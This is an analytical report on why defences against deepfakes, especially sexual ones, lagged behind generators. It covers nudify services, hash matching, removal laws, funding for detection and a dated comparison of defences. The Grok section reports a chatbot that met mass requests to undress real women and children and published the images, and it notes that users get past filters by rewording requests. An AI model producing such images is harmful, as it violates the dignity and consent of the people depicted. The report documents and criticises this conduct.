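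Most technical defences at the time were aimed at threats other than sexual images. DARPA was worried about forged evidence and propaganda. According to *Deepfakes Go Mainstream*, Facebook announced its $10 million detection effort after a fake video of its chief executive circulated. Even the foreword to Deeptrace's *The State of Deepfakes* (2019) warned that democracies were at risk without countermeasures. Henry Ajder, the company's head of research, complained to Tech Times (2019) that the debate was all about politics and fraud while pornography was already "harming a lot of women". Some states responded with laws. Tech Brew (2019) reported that California had given people the right to sue anyone who made pornographic deepfakes of them, and that Virginia had extended its ban on non-consensual pornography to cover deepfakes.

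### From face swaps to "nudify" services

The services that Deeptrace found typically needed about 250 photographs of the victim, but DeepNude, a desktop program that appeared in June 2019, needed only one. Its developer had already trained it on pictures of naked women, so it could redraw a photograph of any clothed woman to show her nude. As with voice cloning, the slow training happened only once, and the program then took seconds to make an image of each new victim.

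The developer withdrew DeepNude within days of a VICE article about it and said that the world was not ready, but people already had copies. In 2020 Sensity, formerly Deeptrace, found that a bot on Telegram had made fake nudes of more than 100,000 women, many of them private individuals.

Websites and phone apps that digitally undress people in photographs are now called nudify services. Graphika, a firm that studies online networks, counted 24 million visitors to 34 providers in September 2023. Indicator counted an average of 18.5 million monthly visitors to 85 sites in the first half of 2025, and estimated that the sites might earn up to $36 million a year. The two counts used different lists of services, so the lower figure doesn't show a decline. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store that could do this.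 Together they had more than 700 million downloads, though many users presumably wanted them for other purposes.

### Why exposing the fake does little

Visitors to a site devoted to deepfakes already know that the images are synthetic, and often come for that reason. A woman whose colleagues pass round a fake nude of her is humiliated whether or not they believe it is real. Even a perfect detector, or a watermark that survived every screenshot, would do almost nothing to reduce this harm.

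Provenance records don't help much either. Nobody in these cases needs proof that a real photograph is real, and the audience already knows that the fake images are AI-made.

A detector can sometimes help a victim show that an image is fake, for example when a teacher's employer has received it anonymously or when someone is being blackmailed. A platform could also use a detector to find images for its staff to review. But a detector can't tell whether the person in the picture consented, which is what matters. A real intimate photograph that a former partner posts in revenge is just as harmful as a fake, and a platform that removes both doesn't have to tell them apart.

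The useful defences therefore make such images harder to produce, or stop them from spreading.

### How hash matching blocks copies

A platform could not use the kind of hash in Friedman's camera to block a picture, because a slightly smaller copy would have a different hash. In 2009 Microsoft and Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which finds copies of known child abuse images with a perceptual hash. This kind of hash stays nearly the same when somebody resizes or compresses the picture.

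A very simple perceptual hash works like this:

1. The software shrinks the picture to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares.
2. It works out the average brightness of the 64 squares.
3. It writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each of the others, which gives a hash of 64 digits.
4. It compares this with every hash on a list of banned pictures, and reports a match if no more than, say, 10 digits differ.

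Suppose a picture has only four squares, of brightness 200, 180, 60 and 40. The average is 120 and the hash is 1100, with a 1 for each square brighter than the average and a 0 for each darker one. If someone darkens the whole picture by 20, the average falls to 100 and the hash is still 1100.

The tolerance of 10 digits catches altered copies but also allows accidental matches. If the digits of unrelated pictures behaved like coin tosses, then for a hash of *n* digits and a tolerance of *t*,

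chance of an accidental match = [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *t*)] / 2^*n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* places out of *n*. For 64 digits and a tolerance of 10, this is about 1 in 100 million. That sounds safe, but a list of a million banned pictures gives each innocent upload a million chances to match, and about 1% of uploads would then be flagged wrongly. Practical systems use longer hashes. PDQ, which Facebook released in 2019, has 256 digits, and with its usual tolerance of 31 the same formula gives a negligible chance. Real pictures resemble one another more than coin tosses do, so platforms still need people to check some matches.

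People can't see a picture by looking at its hash, so companies can share lists of hashes without sharing the pictures, which matters a great deal to victims. In 2017 Facebook tested a scheme in Australia that asked people to send it the intimate pictures they feared someone would post, and an employee looked at each one before the company hashed it. StopNCII, which the British charity SWGfL launched with Meta in December 2021, instead makes the hash on the victim's own phone or computer, and only the hash leaves the device. Participating platforms then check uploads against the list. Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, quotes the charity's chief executive as saying that this also works for AI-made deepfakes.

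Hash matching can detect a picture only after somebody has obtained a copy and hashed it. A woman can hash a photograph she took herself before anyone posts it, but she often learns of a deepfake only once it is circulating. A forger can also make another fake in seconds, and its hash won't be on any list. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery and gets it removed, identified 3,440 AI-made videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Each new video can circulate until somebody finds and hashes it.

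### Removal within 48 hours

The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or AI-made. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explain in *TAKE IT DOWN Act* that the criminal ban applied at once, while platforms had a year to prepare for their duties. Since 19 May 2026, platforms must offer a way to request removal and take down the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request.

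The Federal Trade Commission enforces the platforms' duties. Shortly before the deadline, it wrote to fifteen large companies, including Apple, Meta, TikTok and X, and opened a website for complaints (FTC, 2026). It then warned twelve nudify companies that they could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to a second notice (FTC, 2026). Those warnings show a gap in the law, because the agency accused the companies of having no process for removing images from their own sites, not of making the images.

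Prosecutors have produced the clearest results so far. In June 2026 US authorities seized two domains that had published hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of famous women, and French police arrested a suspect in Nice. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* calls this the first domain seizure under the Act. The site had "fake" in its name, so visitors would have learned nothing from a detector. In a separate case in Brooklyn, prosecutors charged two men with posting thousands of images and videos of actresses, politicians and people they knew, according to the Department's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*.

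There is less evidence on whether platforms meet the 48-hour deadline. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) was inviting victims to report those that didn't. Complaints can reveal bad platforms, but not what share of requests succeed. Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation worry that a short deadline will lead platforms to delete lawful material whenever anyone complains. That seems a real risk, since checking a complaint takes time and the Act penalises a platform for keeping an image but not for removing one.

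The "identical copies" standard is also weak, because a cropped picture is not identical. The agency has advised companies to use hashing to stop removed images from reappearing (National Law Review, 2026), but companies are not required to follow this advice.

The British regulator Ofcom recommended in May 2026 that certain sites and apps adopt hash matching (*Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images*, 2026). They have until 30 September to adopt it or show that other measures work equally well. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide revenue. New British legislation also bans nudification tools and requires removal within 48 hours of a report.

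### Hosts, payment firms and app stores

An anonymous owner of a nudify service who lives abroad can ignore a court, but still needs somebody to host the website and process payments. Indicator found in 2025 that Amazon or Cloudflare provided services to 62 of the 85 nudify sites it examined, and that Google's log-in button worked on 54. These companies could withdraw their services without any new technology.

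Such pressure has sometimes worked. Mr. Deepfakes, the largest site for deepfake pornography, closed in May 2025 after a company it relied on stopped serving it. That same month Civitai, a website for sharing image models and their output, banned content depicting real people, partly because of demands from payment firms. After the Tech Transparency Project's report, Apple and Google removed some of the apps it had found. Ofcom can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to stop doing business with a platform, or internet providers to block it, but only in the most serious cases.

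The weakness is that a site can find another host, and an app can return under a new name. But with each move the service spends money and loses customers, which matters for a business that depends on casual users.

### Grok in January 2026

A filter inside the generator acts before any other defence. It can block a request to undress someone, or check the finished picture and withhold it. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is an example of a popular generator that lacked effective filters of this kind.

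Grok has its own account on Musk's social network X. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to alter photographs of real women and children, for example by removing their clothes or putting them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, based on separate estimates by The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit. Grok made them in nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

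The Center's own total is higher. It took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made over eleven days and, with the help of AI, classified 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, which implies a total of about 3 million. Sampling error is only about 30,000 images either way, so the main uncertainty is what the Center counted. Its definition included people in underwear or swimwear, as The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* notes, and it didn't examine whether the people had consented. Musk, for example, reposted a picture of himself in a bikini. The number of images that wronged somebody is therefore smaller than 3 million, but probably still very large. Computer Weekly (2026) reported that a third analysis, by AI Forensics, found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images it studied, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women.

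Platforms can't keep up with that volume by removing images on request. The Center's total works out at about 190 sexualised images a minute. At that rate, Grok would have made almost 550,000 more in the 48 hours that American law now gives a platform to remove an image after a request.

Around 9 January, X first limited image generation on the network to paying users. On 14 January, xAI announced limits on image editing for all Grok users, according to *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (Muvija M, 2026). A week later, Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted that the standalone Grok app was reportedly still undressing people in images.

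Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok. Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, but in February it found that the law let it investigate only X, not xAI, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). In October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and complaints. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open, with no finding, nine months after it began. The European Commission was still investigating in December.

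### Missing safeguards or unused ones

The safeguards that Grok needed were well known. In 2022 OpenAI's DALL-E 2 refused sexual requests, and until September of that year it did not let users edit photographs of real faces. xAI introduced restrictions within about three weeks of the first wave of requests, which suggests that it did not need new technology to do so.

The legal scholar Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argues that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She cites a report that its safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, but she found that none of the three annual risk reports X has filed under it mentioned Grok. The motive is her interpretation, but the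 rest of the evidence also suggests that xAI neglected a known defence.

Filters would not have stopped everything. Users find wordings that a filter misses, and a filter strict enough to block every bikini would annoy people editing their own holiday pictures. The operators of nudify services don't want filters, and can remove any that come with an open image generator. No known technical safeguard works on these services without the operators' cooperation, so the law has to act on the operators or their suppliers.

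According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), a European ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 prohibits selling AI systems made to create sexual images of people without their consent, and selling AI systems that lack reasonable safeguards against creating them. The second part could apply to a general-purpose chatbot. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs new rules as much as it needs to enforce its existing ones.

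Minnesota has also passed a ban, and xAI has sued to block it. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns nudify apps and Grok's conduct but thinks xAI has a good case because the law is so broad that it violates the constitutional protection of free speech.

### The lag for hash matching

| Stage | Generators of sexual deepfakes | Hash matching | Lag |
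|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | November 2017 | 2009 (PhotoDNA) | −8 years |
| Tool for non-experts | January 2018 | December 2021 (StopNCII) | about +4 years |
| Wide deployment | by September 2023 | December 2021 (Facebook and Instagram); September 2026 (UK deadline) | about −2 or +3 years |
| Proven performance in the field | 2018 | not yet | more than 8 years |

The generator's date in the third row is the month of Graphika's count. The earlier date for the defence favours it, because hash matching on Facebook did nothing about sites that specialised in deepfakes. PhotoDNA has a long record of finding known child abuse images, but there seem to be no public figures on the share of sexual deepfakes that hash matching stops.

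Defences did have an eight-year head start, because the technique behind PhotoDNA works on any picture, even though Microsoft built it for a different kind of image. But twelve years passed before adults could use a similar tool to protect their own pictures across several platforms without showing them to anyone.

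## Who paid for generation, detection and provenance

Lack of money may explain why defences came late. In *Top AI researchers race to detect ‘deepfake’ videos*, a June 2019 Washington Post article reprinted by Valley News, Harwell (2019) wrote that people in AI had long given detection less attention and funding than generation. He quoted Nasir Memon, a computer scientist at New York University, who said, "There's no money to be made out of detecting these things." Publicly available funding figures are patchy but good enough to test part of this explanation.

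### DARPA's budgets for detection

DARPA provided much of the money for deepfake detection research in 2019. The table gives the budgets of its two programmes in millions of dollars. US fiscal years start in October of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | MediFor | SemaFor |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 17.0 | |
| 2017 | 19.1 | |
| 2018 | 28.9 (planned) | |
| 2019 | 17.5 | |
| 2020 | 5.3 | 9.7 |
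| 2021 | ended | 19.7 |
| 2022 | | 23.4 (requested) |
| 2023 | | about 22 |
| 2024 | | 18 (requested) |

The figures up to 2018 come from budget documents that DARPA prepared in May 2017 and February 2018. The later ones come from the Congressional Research Service's 2020 briefing *Deep Fakes and National Security* and its updates. The 2023 figure is inferred from the Service's statement that DARPA's request for 2024 was $18 million, $4 million below the 2023 appropriation.

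DARPA's budget plans and requests are a poor guide to what its programmes receive. It planned to spend $22.5 million on MediFor in 2017, but the final figure was $19.1 million. For 2019 it requested $23 million and received $17.5 million. SemaFor received $19.7 million in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service, more than the expected $17.6 million. The table adds up to about $181 million over nine years, but about $70 million of that, from three of the years, is plans and requests. If DARPA received a quarter less than it wanted in those three years, the total would be about $163 million.

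DARPA's spending followed MediFor's schedule rather than the growth of the threat. MediFor had received about $36 million by the end of September 2017, before the Reddit user who gave deepfakes their name had posted any. As face-swapping software spread, funding fell from a planned $28.9 million in 2018 to $15 million for both programmes together in 2020. DARPA said it proposed the 2019 cut because development work was winding down as MediFor moved on to testing.

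Detection was a small part of DARPA's spending on AI. The Cipher Brief's opinion column *DARPA's Focus on 'Manipulated Media' Lays Out Technology for Combatting Disinformation* says the agency put more than $2 billion into over 30 AI programmes between 2018 and about the start of 2024. The budgets for its detection programmes, MediFor and SemaFor, in fiscal years 2018 to 2023 add up to about 6% of that.

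The money went mainly to universities and contractors. A team of seven universities led by Purdue received a four-year, $4.4 million grant for its part of MediFor, an average of about $157,000 a year per university, according to I-Connect007's *System Might Detect Doctored Images and Videos for the Military*. Military & Aerospace Electronics reported some larger contracts for SemaFor, including $11 million for the research institute SRI International and $11.9 million each for the companies Kitware and PAR Government Systems. DARPA also brought in Google and NVIDIA, which develop generators, to help anticipate future threats (DARPA, 2021).

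DARPA did not design either programme mainly for the public. DARPA (2019) named intelligence agencies, the military and law enforcement as the main users of SemaFor's tools, and said it might also pass them to social media platforms. In March 2024, when SemaFor was in its final phase, DARPA's *Deepfake Defense Tech Ready for Commercialization, Transition* (2024) called on industry and universities to build on the agency's investments. That December, DARPA (2024) was still holding workshops to assess commercial uses for what appears to be SemaFor's technology. According to Biometric Update, five months later DARPA was paying a contractor, Aptima, to find markets.

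SemaFor ended in September 2024, and no DARPA programme of similar size seems to have replaced it. The Digital Safety Research Institute, a unit of the non-profit UL Research Institutes, agreed with DARPA to continue some of SemaFor's work. DARPA announced in March 2025 that the institute runs the programme's open competition for detectors of AI images and awards research grants.

### Facebook's $10 million and a law on research

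Facebook's technology chief, Mike Schroepfer, shared Memon's view that too little money went to detection. According to Engadget, he was frustrated that smart researchers were putting so much effort into better deepfakes "without the commensurate sort of investment in detection methodologies". MIT Technology Review's *Facebook is making AI deepfakes to head off a disinformation disaster* reports that when the company announced the Deepfake Detection Challenge in 2019, he said he did not want deepfakes to become a massive problem before Facebook had invested heavily in research.

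Facebook's *Deepfake Detection Challenge launches with new dataset and Kaggle site* puts the company's awards and grants for the contest at more than $10 million. Amazon's cloud division offered up to $1 million in computing credits. Facebook's $10 million was two-thirds of what DARPA received for both its programmes in fiscal 2020, so it made a real difference to a small field. Facebook took in that much revenue about every 75 minutes in 2019. A contest that ends after a few months doesn't pay anyone to retrain the winning detectors when new generators come out.

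In December 2020, Congress passed the Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act. It directs the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, to support work on synthetic and manipulated content, and NIST to support research on the measurements and standards that developers need for tools to examine such content. An instruction like this may not add much money, because the agencies have to fund the work from their existing budgets unless Congress gives them more.

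### Start-ups on both sides

The table shows investment rounds of at least $10 million, in millions of dollars, that four companies whose main product is synthetic media and three detection companies announced from 2023 to 2025. Comparing detection budgets with all spending on AI would be misleading, since most of that money pays for chatbots, coding tools and data centres.

| Company | Main product | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
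|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Synthetic voices | 19 | 80 | 180 | 279 |
| Runway | Video generation | 141 | 0 | 308 | 449 |
| Synthesia | Video presenters | 90 | 0 | 180 | 270 |
| Black Forest Labs | Image generation | not yet founded | 31 | 300 | 331 |
| Reality Defender | Detection | 15 | 18 | 0 | 33 |
| Clarity | Detection | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| GetReal | Detection | 0 | 0 | 17.5 | 17.5 |

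The four generator companies raised about $1.33 billion, about 20 times the $66.5 million that the three detection companies raised. ElevenLabs raised another $500 million in February 2026.

The ratio depends heavily on which companies are in the table. Pindrop, the company that traced the Biden robocall, borrowed $100 million in 2024, and counting that loan would lower the ratio to 8 to 1. Luma AI, another video company, raised $900 million in November 2025, and adding only that investment would raise the ratio to about 34 to 1. Midjourney, one of the best-known image generators, is not in the table because it has funded itself through subscriptions, without outside investors. The table also omits Google's spending on its watermark, SynthID, and the generators of OpenAI and Google, because those companies pay for their generators out of much larger budgets. The ratio is therefore very uncertain,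 but it is hard to find a reasonable list of companies on which detection received more money than generation.

### One detection researcher for every hundred

The best-known comparison is of headcount, not spending. Hany Farid told The Washington Post in 2019 that detection researchers were "outgunned" and that about 100 people were working on making synthetic video for each one working on detecting it.

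Farid knew the field well, but his 100 to 1 figure was an estimate given in an interview. He also had an interest in the subject through a financial stake in Truepic and research funding from DARPA, according to The Wall Street Journal's *‘Deepfakes’ Trigger a Race to Fight Manipulated Photos and Videos* (2019). He later co-founded GetReal. There seems to be no published count of researchers or papers that would confirm or refute the figure, and the result would depend on whether the count included people making effects for films and games.

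The Deepfake Detection Challenge is a reason not to take Farid's ratio of synthesis researchers to detection researchers literally. The contest drew 2,114 participants within a few months. If all of them were detection researchers, the ratio would imply more than 200,000 people working on video synthesis, which is hard to believe. Most entrants were presumably not specialists, so Farid's estimate didn't include them. But the turnout suggests that a $1 million prize could ease the shortage by attracting many more people to detection, at least for a while.

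### Who finances Content Credentials

No public total exists for spending on provenance, because much of it is the working time of companies' own engineers. C2PA belongs to the Joint Development Foundation, a part of the non-profit Linux Foundation that hosts shared industry standards. C2PA's member companies pay fees and send staff to write the specification. Adobe leads the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard and offers free software for using it.

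The members have different reasons to pay. Adobe sells editing software, and customers who need an unbroken record of edits have a reason to use programs that keep one. Sony and Leica get a feature to advertise to news photographers. The BBC can show which reports are really its own. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI need an accepted way to mark what their generators produce, especially now that European and Californian law requires marking.

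Truepic is the clearest example of a company that sells provenance. It raised $26 million in 2021 in a round led by Microsoft's venture fund, and its customers include insurers and lenders that want proof of what a photograph shows. Insurers pay for this because they lose their own money when they accept a doctored photograph of a damaged car.

Social platforms have less reason to pay, because they have to spend money to keep credentials and build a label people can understand, while the benefit goes mainly to their users and to photographers. Meta and Google both sit on the steering committee of C2PA, the group that writes the standard, but both own platforms that failed to label much of the AI content in Indicator's audits. Joining the group costs them little compared with changing what billions of people see.

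### Who benefits from a detector

A company that buys a training video from Synthesia saves the cost of a studio and actors, so Synthesia can charge for part of that saving. Detection is harder to sell because it often protects people other than the buyer. If a platform catches a fake advertisement in which a famous investor appears to recommend a fraud, the people who would have lost their savings benefit most. They don't know that the platform protected them, and the platform can't charge them for it.

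Suppose a detector costs a platform $3 million a year. It saves the platform $1 million in complaints and staff time, and saves everyone else $20 million in fraud. Buying it would leave society $18 million better off and the platform $2 million worse off, so a platform that considers only its own profit doesn't buy it. In general, with *b* for the buyer's benefit, *B* for everyone else's and *c* for the cost,

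society gains if *b* + *B* > *c*, but the buyer gains only if *b* > *c*.

Economists call *B* a positive externality. A government can address it by paying for the detector, as DARPA paid for the research, or by fining platforms that spread illegal fakes, which increases *b*.

If this explains the shortage of money, detection should sell well wherever the buyer bears the losses. Banks are a good test. In the earlier example, a bank's detector caught nearly all of the ten fake calls and wrongly flagged about 259 honest customers. If each successful fraud would cost the bank $5,000, the detector saves it nearly $50,000. Asking those 259 customers a security question, at $2 each, costs about $520. Unless the detector is very expensive, the bank should buy it.

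Banks and similar firms do buy detection products. Pindrop, which sells to call centres, raised $90 million in 2018, over four years before ElevenLabs opened its voice-cloning service. iProov, a British company that checks whether someone opening an account is a live person on camera, raised $70 million in 2022. Even in June 2019, when Memon said there was no money in detection, the start-up Amber was testing its product with companies that feared fake videos of their chief executives. So Memon was wrong about detection in general, but he had a point about the kind that protects the public.

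A university that buys an AI text detector gets most of the benefit, because the detector protects the value of its degrees, but a wrongly accused student bears much of the harm from a false alarm. The university therefore has less reason to ask how often the detector is wrong, which may help explain why text detectors sold so well before there was good evidence that they worked.

The public depends on charity for detection tools when nobody has a strong enough reason to buy them. TrueMedia.org, a non-profit that ran a free checking service, was founded for the 2024 American election and closed in January 2025.

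### How much the money explains

The spending figures alone can't show that defences lagged because they were underfunded. DARPA's contracts paid for research, whereas an investment in ElevenLabs or Runway also pays for salespeople, advertising and the computers that serve customers. A 20 to 1 difference in investment could therefore correspond to a much smaller difference in research spending.

The first face-swap software is the hardest case for the explanation. MediFor had received $36 million before the software appeared, and the people who made the software seem to have been hobbyists with home computers. They did have free machine-learning software, on which Google and others had spent a great deal. Still, more money for MediFor in 2017 would probably not have given the public a detector by January 2018, because DARPA was developing MediFor's tools for government analysts.

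Poor performance may also have caused the lack of investment. In the same 2019 interview, Memon said of his 15 years of work on detection, "It doesn't work." If investors agreed, they stayed away because the product was bad, and more money might only have bought more detectors that failed on the next generator. Later research on retraining suggests that he was too pessimistic about images and that the useful spending is fairly modest. Retraining takes little computation, so most of the cost of staying current would be paying people to collect new fakes and test the results. That requires steady funding for as long as generators keep changing, which neither a four-year programme nor a contest provides.

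The difference between banks and private individuals is better evidence that incentives matter, because both need software that recognises cloned voices. Banks could buy it, but a grandmother who gets a call from someone imitating her grandson still has no such software on her phone. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of money, because a bank can deal with a false alarm by asking the caller another question, while a phone company that wrongly interrupts a call about a real family emergency has no such easy remedy.

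## What the cases share, why defences lagged and what the lag cost

A shortage of money explains part of the delay. The table compares all seven defences, which makes the other causes easier to see. Each cell gives the generator's date, the defence's date and, in brackets, the lag.

| Defence | Invention | Tool for non-experts | Wide deployment | Proven performance in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
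| Signed photographs | 2014; 1993 (−21 years) | 2022; 2002 or 2021 (−20 or −1 years) | 2023; 2025 at the earliest (at least +2 years) | 2023; not yet (over 3 years) |
| Face-swap detectors | Nov 2017; 2007 or June 2018 (−10 years or +7 months) | Jan 2018; after Oct 2020 (over 2½ years) | by May 2020; by June 2020 (unclear) | 2018; not yet (over 8 years) |
| Fake-speech detectors | 2017; 2015 or earlier (−2 years or more) | Jan 2023; 2024 (about +1 year) | 2023; by 2026 (up to +3 years) | Jan 2024; not yet (nearly 3 years) |
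| AI-text detectors | Feb 2019; May 2019 (+3 months) | May 2019; June 2019 (+1 month) | Nov 2022; Apr 2023 (+5 months) | 2023; not yet (about 3 years) |
| Image watermarks | 2014; 1990s (−15 years or more) | 2022; Nov 2025 (about +3 years) | 2023; 2025 or May 2026 (+2 to +3 years) | 2023; not yet (over 3 years) |
| Text watermarks | Feb 2019; 2022 (about +3 years) | May 2019; not yet for ChatGPT or Claude (over 7 years) | Nov 2022; 2024 or late 2026 (+1½ or +4 years) | 2023; not yet (about 3 years) |
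| Hash matching | Nov 2017; 2009 (−8 years) | Jan 2018; Dec 2021 (about +4 years) | by Sept 2023; Dec 2021 or Sept 2026 (−2 or +3 years) | 2018; not yet (over 8 years) |

When a defence has two dates, the lag depends on which version counts. For face swaps, the last lag runs to December 2026 because detectors still did badly on suspicious videos from 2024.

### How the early leads disappeared

Friedman designed his camera in 1993 and GANs arrived in 2014, so the lag at invention is 1993 − 2014, or −21 years. The Pixel 10 went on sale in 2025, two years after image generators reached search engines and ordinary editing software, so the lag at wide deployment is +2 years. The lead disappeared because signed photographs took 32 years to get from invention to wide deployment, while image generators took nine:

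lag at deployment = lag at invention + defence's spreading time − generator's spreading time = −21 + 32 − 9 = +2 years.

The same calculation works for face swaps, measured from invention to a tool that non-experts could use. The blink test came seven months after the first deepfakes. Face swapping became a program that anyone could install within two months, but detectors were still not a public tool 28 months after the blink test. The lag is therefore at least 7 + 28 − 2 = 33 months, or 2¾ years. Dating the detectors from 2007 would turn the seven-month delay into a ten-year lead, but the lag would still be at least 33 months because the detectors' time to reach the public would increase by the same amount as their start date moved back.

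Four of the seven defences clearly existed before the matching generators: signed photographs, image watermarks, hash matching and detectors of fake speech. None clearly reached wide deployment before the generators did. Facebook and Instagram adopted hash matching early, but the sites that specialised in deepfakes did not. No defence has yet been shown to work in the field. Text doesn't fit the pattern of early invention and late deployment, because both of its defences came after GPT-2 and text detectors then spread almost as fast as the generators.

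The invention dates are the part of this comparison most open to dispute, because nearly every technology has a cruder ancestor. Counting voice imitation from the late 1980s, for example, would turn the speech detectors' two-year lead into a delay of more than 25 years. Deployment dates are less disputable. The seven rows also amount to about five separate comparisons, because signed photographs and image watermarks are compared with the same generator dates, as are the two defences for text.

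For most of the 32-year history of signed photographs, there were also no generators to defend against. Adobe announced the Content Authenticity Initiative in 2019 and the Pixel 10 followed six years later, whereas image generators took nine years. So the second attempt was late mainly because it started late. If the same companies had begun in 2014 and taken six years, ordinary phones would have been signing photographs in 2020, before popular tools could turn a typed description into a realistic picture, but they would probably have taken longer because fewer companies would have seen a reason to join in 2014. WITNESS was asking for the feature in about 2016, without success.

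### Five explanations for the lag

A detector can't learn from fakes that don't exist yet. The history of face swaps is consistent with this, since the first detector aimed at deepfakes appeared seven months after the deepfakes did. But the need for samples explains a lag of months, not years. Once researchers have samples from a new image generator, retraining a detector takes about a day of computing or less. Signed photographs need no samples, and they still reached the public late. Defenders also don't have to wait for a public release to get samples, although the Grover paper argues that developers should publish their generators.

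Forgers also adapt. A year after the blink test appeared, the latest deepfakes were blinking normally. But defences can fail even when nobody is trying to defeat them. In the Washington Post's test of Content Credentials, all eight platforms removed the credentials from a video that nobody had tried to disguise. A detector trained on earlier generators labelled only 15% of GLIDE's pictures as fake, though GLIDE's developers were presumably trying to make better pictures, not to escape a detector.

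The person who pays for a defence often isn't the one who benefits. In voice cloning, banks bought detectors to protect their own money, while families still have none. The wider funding gap between generators and detectors also fits this pattern. Canon's verification kit is an exception. An insurer that bought one was protecting itself against false claims, so it had a good reason to pay, but the kit still failed because Canon could not keep its keys secret.

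Some defences need many companies to act together. Content Credentials, for example, require the camera, the editing program and the website to keep the record. But Google made the generator, the watermark and the checker for its own AI images, so it needed nobody's agreement to open the checker. Google still took from August 2023 to November 2025 to let ordinary users check a picture in the Gemini app.

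Sexual images are the clearest case of a defence aimed at the wrong harm. DARPA and Facebook paid for software that exposes fakes, which is little help to a woman whose colleagues already know that a picture is fake. Speech researchers similarly concentrated on bank log-ins while fraudsters were phoning grandparents and finance departments. Text detectors are the counterexample, because universities wanted to find AI-written essays and companies sold them software to do that. However, the software spread before anyone had shown that it worked.

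The need for samples and the forgers' adaptation help to explain why detectors struggle in the field, while incentives and the need for joint action help to explain why companies didn't release finished technology. The nearest thing to an experiment on incentives and joint action is the European marking rule, which prompted OpenAI to release a text watermark about three years after it first had one ready. But the rule gave companies a reason to act and applied to their competitors at the same time, so the episode can't show which of the two mattered more.

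A law requiring platforms to install detectors of AI video would help much less. Several of these detectors performed no better than guessing on RA-Bench's crisis footage, and requiring them would mostly produce false alarms.

### One good fake against a defence for everyone

A critic could object that the comparison is unfair, because a generator needs only one good fake to succeed, while a defence has to work on every fake. If a detector catches 95% of fakes and a forger posts 20, each with an independent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

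The objection is partly right about the last column of the table. One picture, of Pope Francis in a puffer jacket, was enough to count image generators as proven, while no defence could qualify with a single success. A fairer standard might require only that a defence has worked well at one well-defined job. Pangram's 2025 results would then probably qualify, which would put text detectors about two years behind the generators, instead of a lag that has reached three years and hasn't ended. Most of the other defences would still have no comparable results on recent synthetic media.

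The objection doesn't affect the first three columns, which only compare when each technology became available. And the defender sometimes has the advantage. If a detector catches 30% of fakes, an account that posts ten has a 97% chance of having at least one caught (1 − 0.7^10), and the platform can then examine the rest. It shouldn't ban the account automatically, though, because with a false-alarm rate of 5%, an account that posts ten real pictures has a 40% chance of being flagged at least once.

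Even where attack is easier than defence, the lag is real and harms victims just as much. The asymmetry is a reason to expect that developing defences before generators will be difficult.

### Whether people can adapt instead

A more relaxed view is that safeguards normally follow new technologies, and that the delay is harmless if people adjust in the meantime. Hugh Zhang argued along these lines when he compared GPT-2 with Photoshop. This view has considerable merit, since a worker can defeat a cloned voice by phoning the finance chief back, which requires no new technology.

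But that works because the worker has another way to check. The victim of a sexual deepfake can't protect herself by becoming harder to fool. In news and politics, people would have to adapt by getting better at recognising fakes or by becoming more suspicious of everything. Researchers have tested how well people do at both.

The most discouraging results come from *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS showed nearly 1,300 North Americans a mix of real media and fakes made with publicly available tools. Participants were right 51.2% of the time, about the same as guessing. They did worst on still images, at 49%, and best on video with sound, at 55%. Only 10.7% recognised the most convincing picture as AI-generated. People also did worse when the speech was in a language they didn't know, and older participants were worse than younger ones at recognising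 fake audio.

Newer generators don't always make fake faces harder to spot. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people on faces from five generators. Each person saw faces from only one generator, mixed with real photographs, and then received one of two kinds of training. General training covered many faults found across the five generators, such as mismatched earrings and odd backgrounds. Specific training covered the faults of the generator that person was tested on. The table shows the share of correct answers on single images before and after training.

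| Generator | General training | Specific training |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 57% → 68% | 58% → 68% |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65% → 72% | 65% → 79% |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 73% → 77% | 70% → 83% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 88% → 81% | 89% → 97% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 75% → 76% | 82% → 94% |

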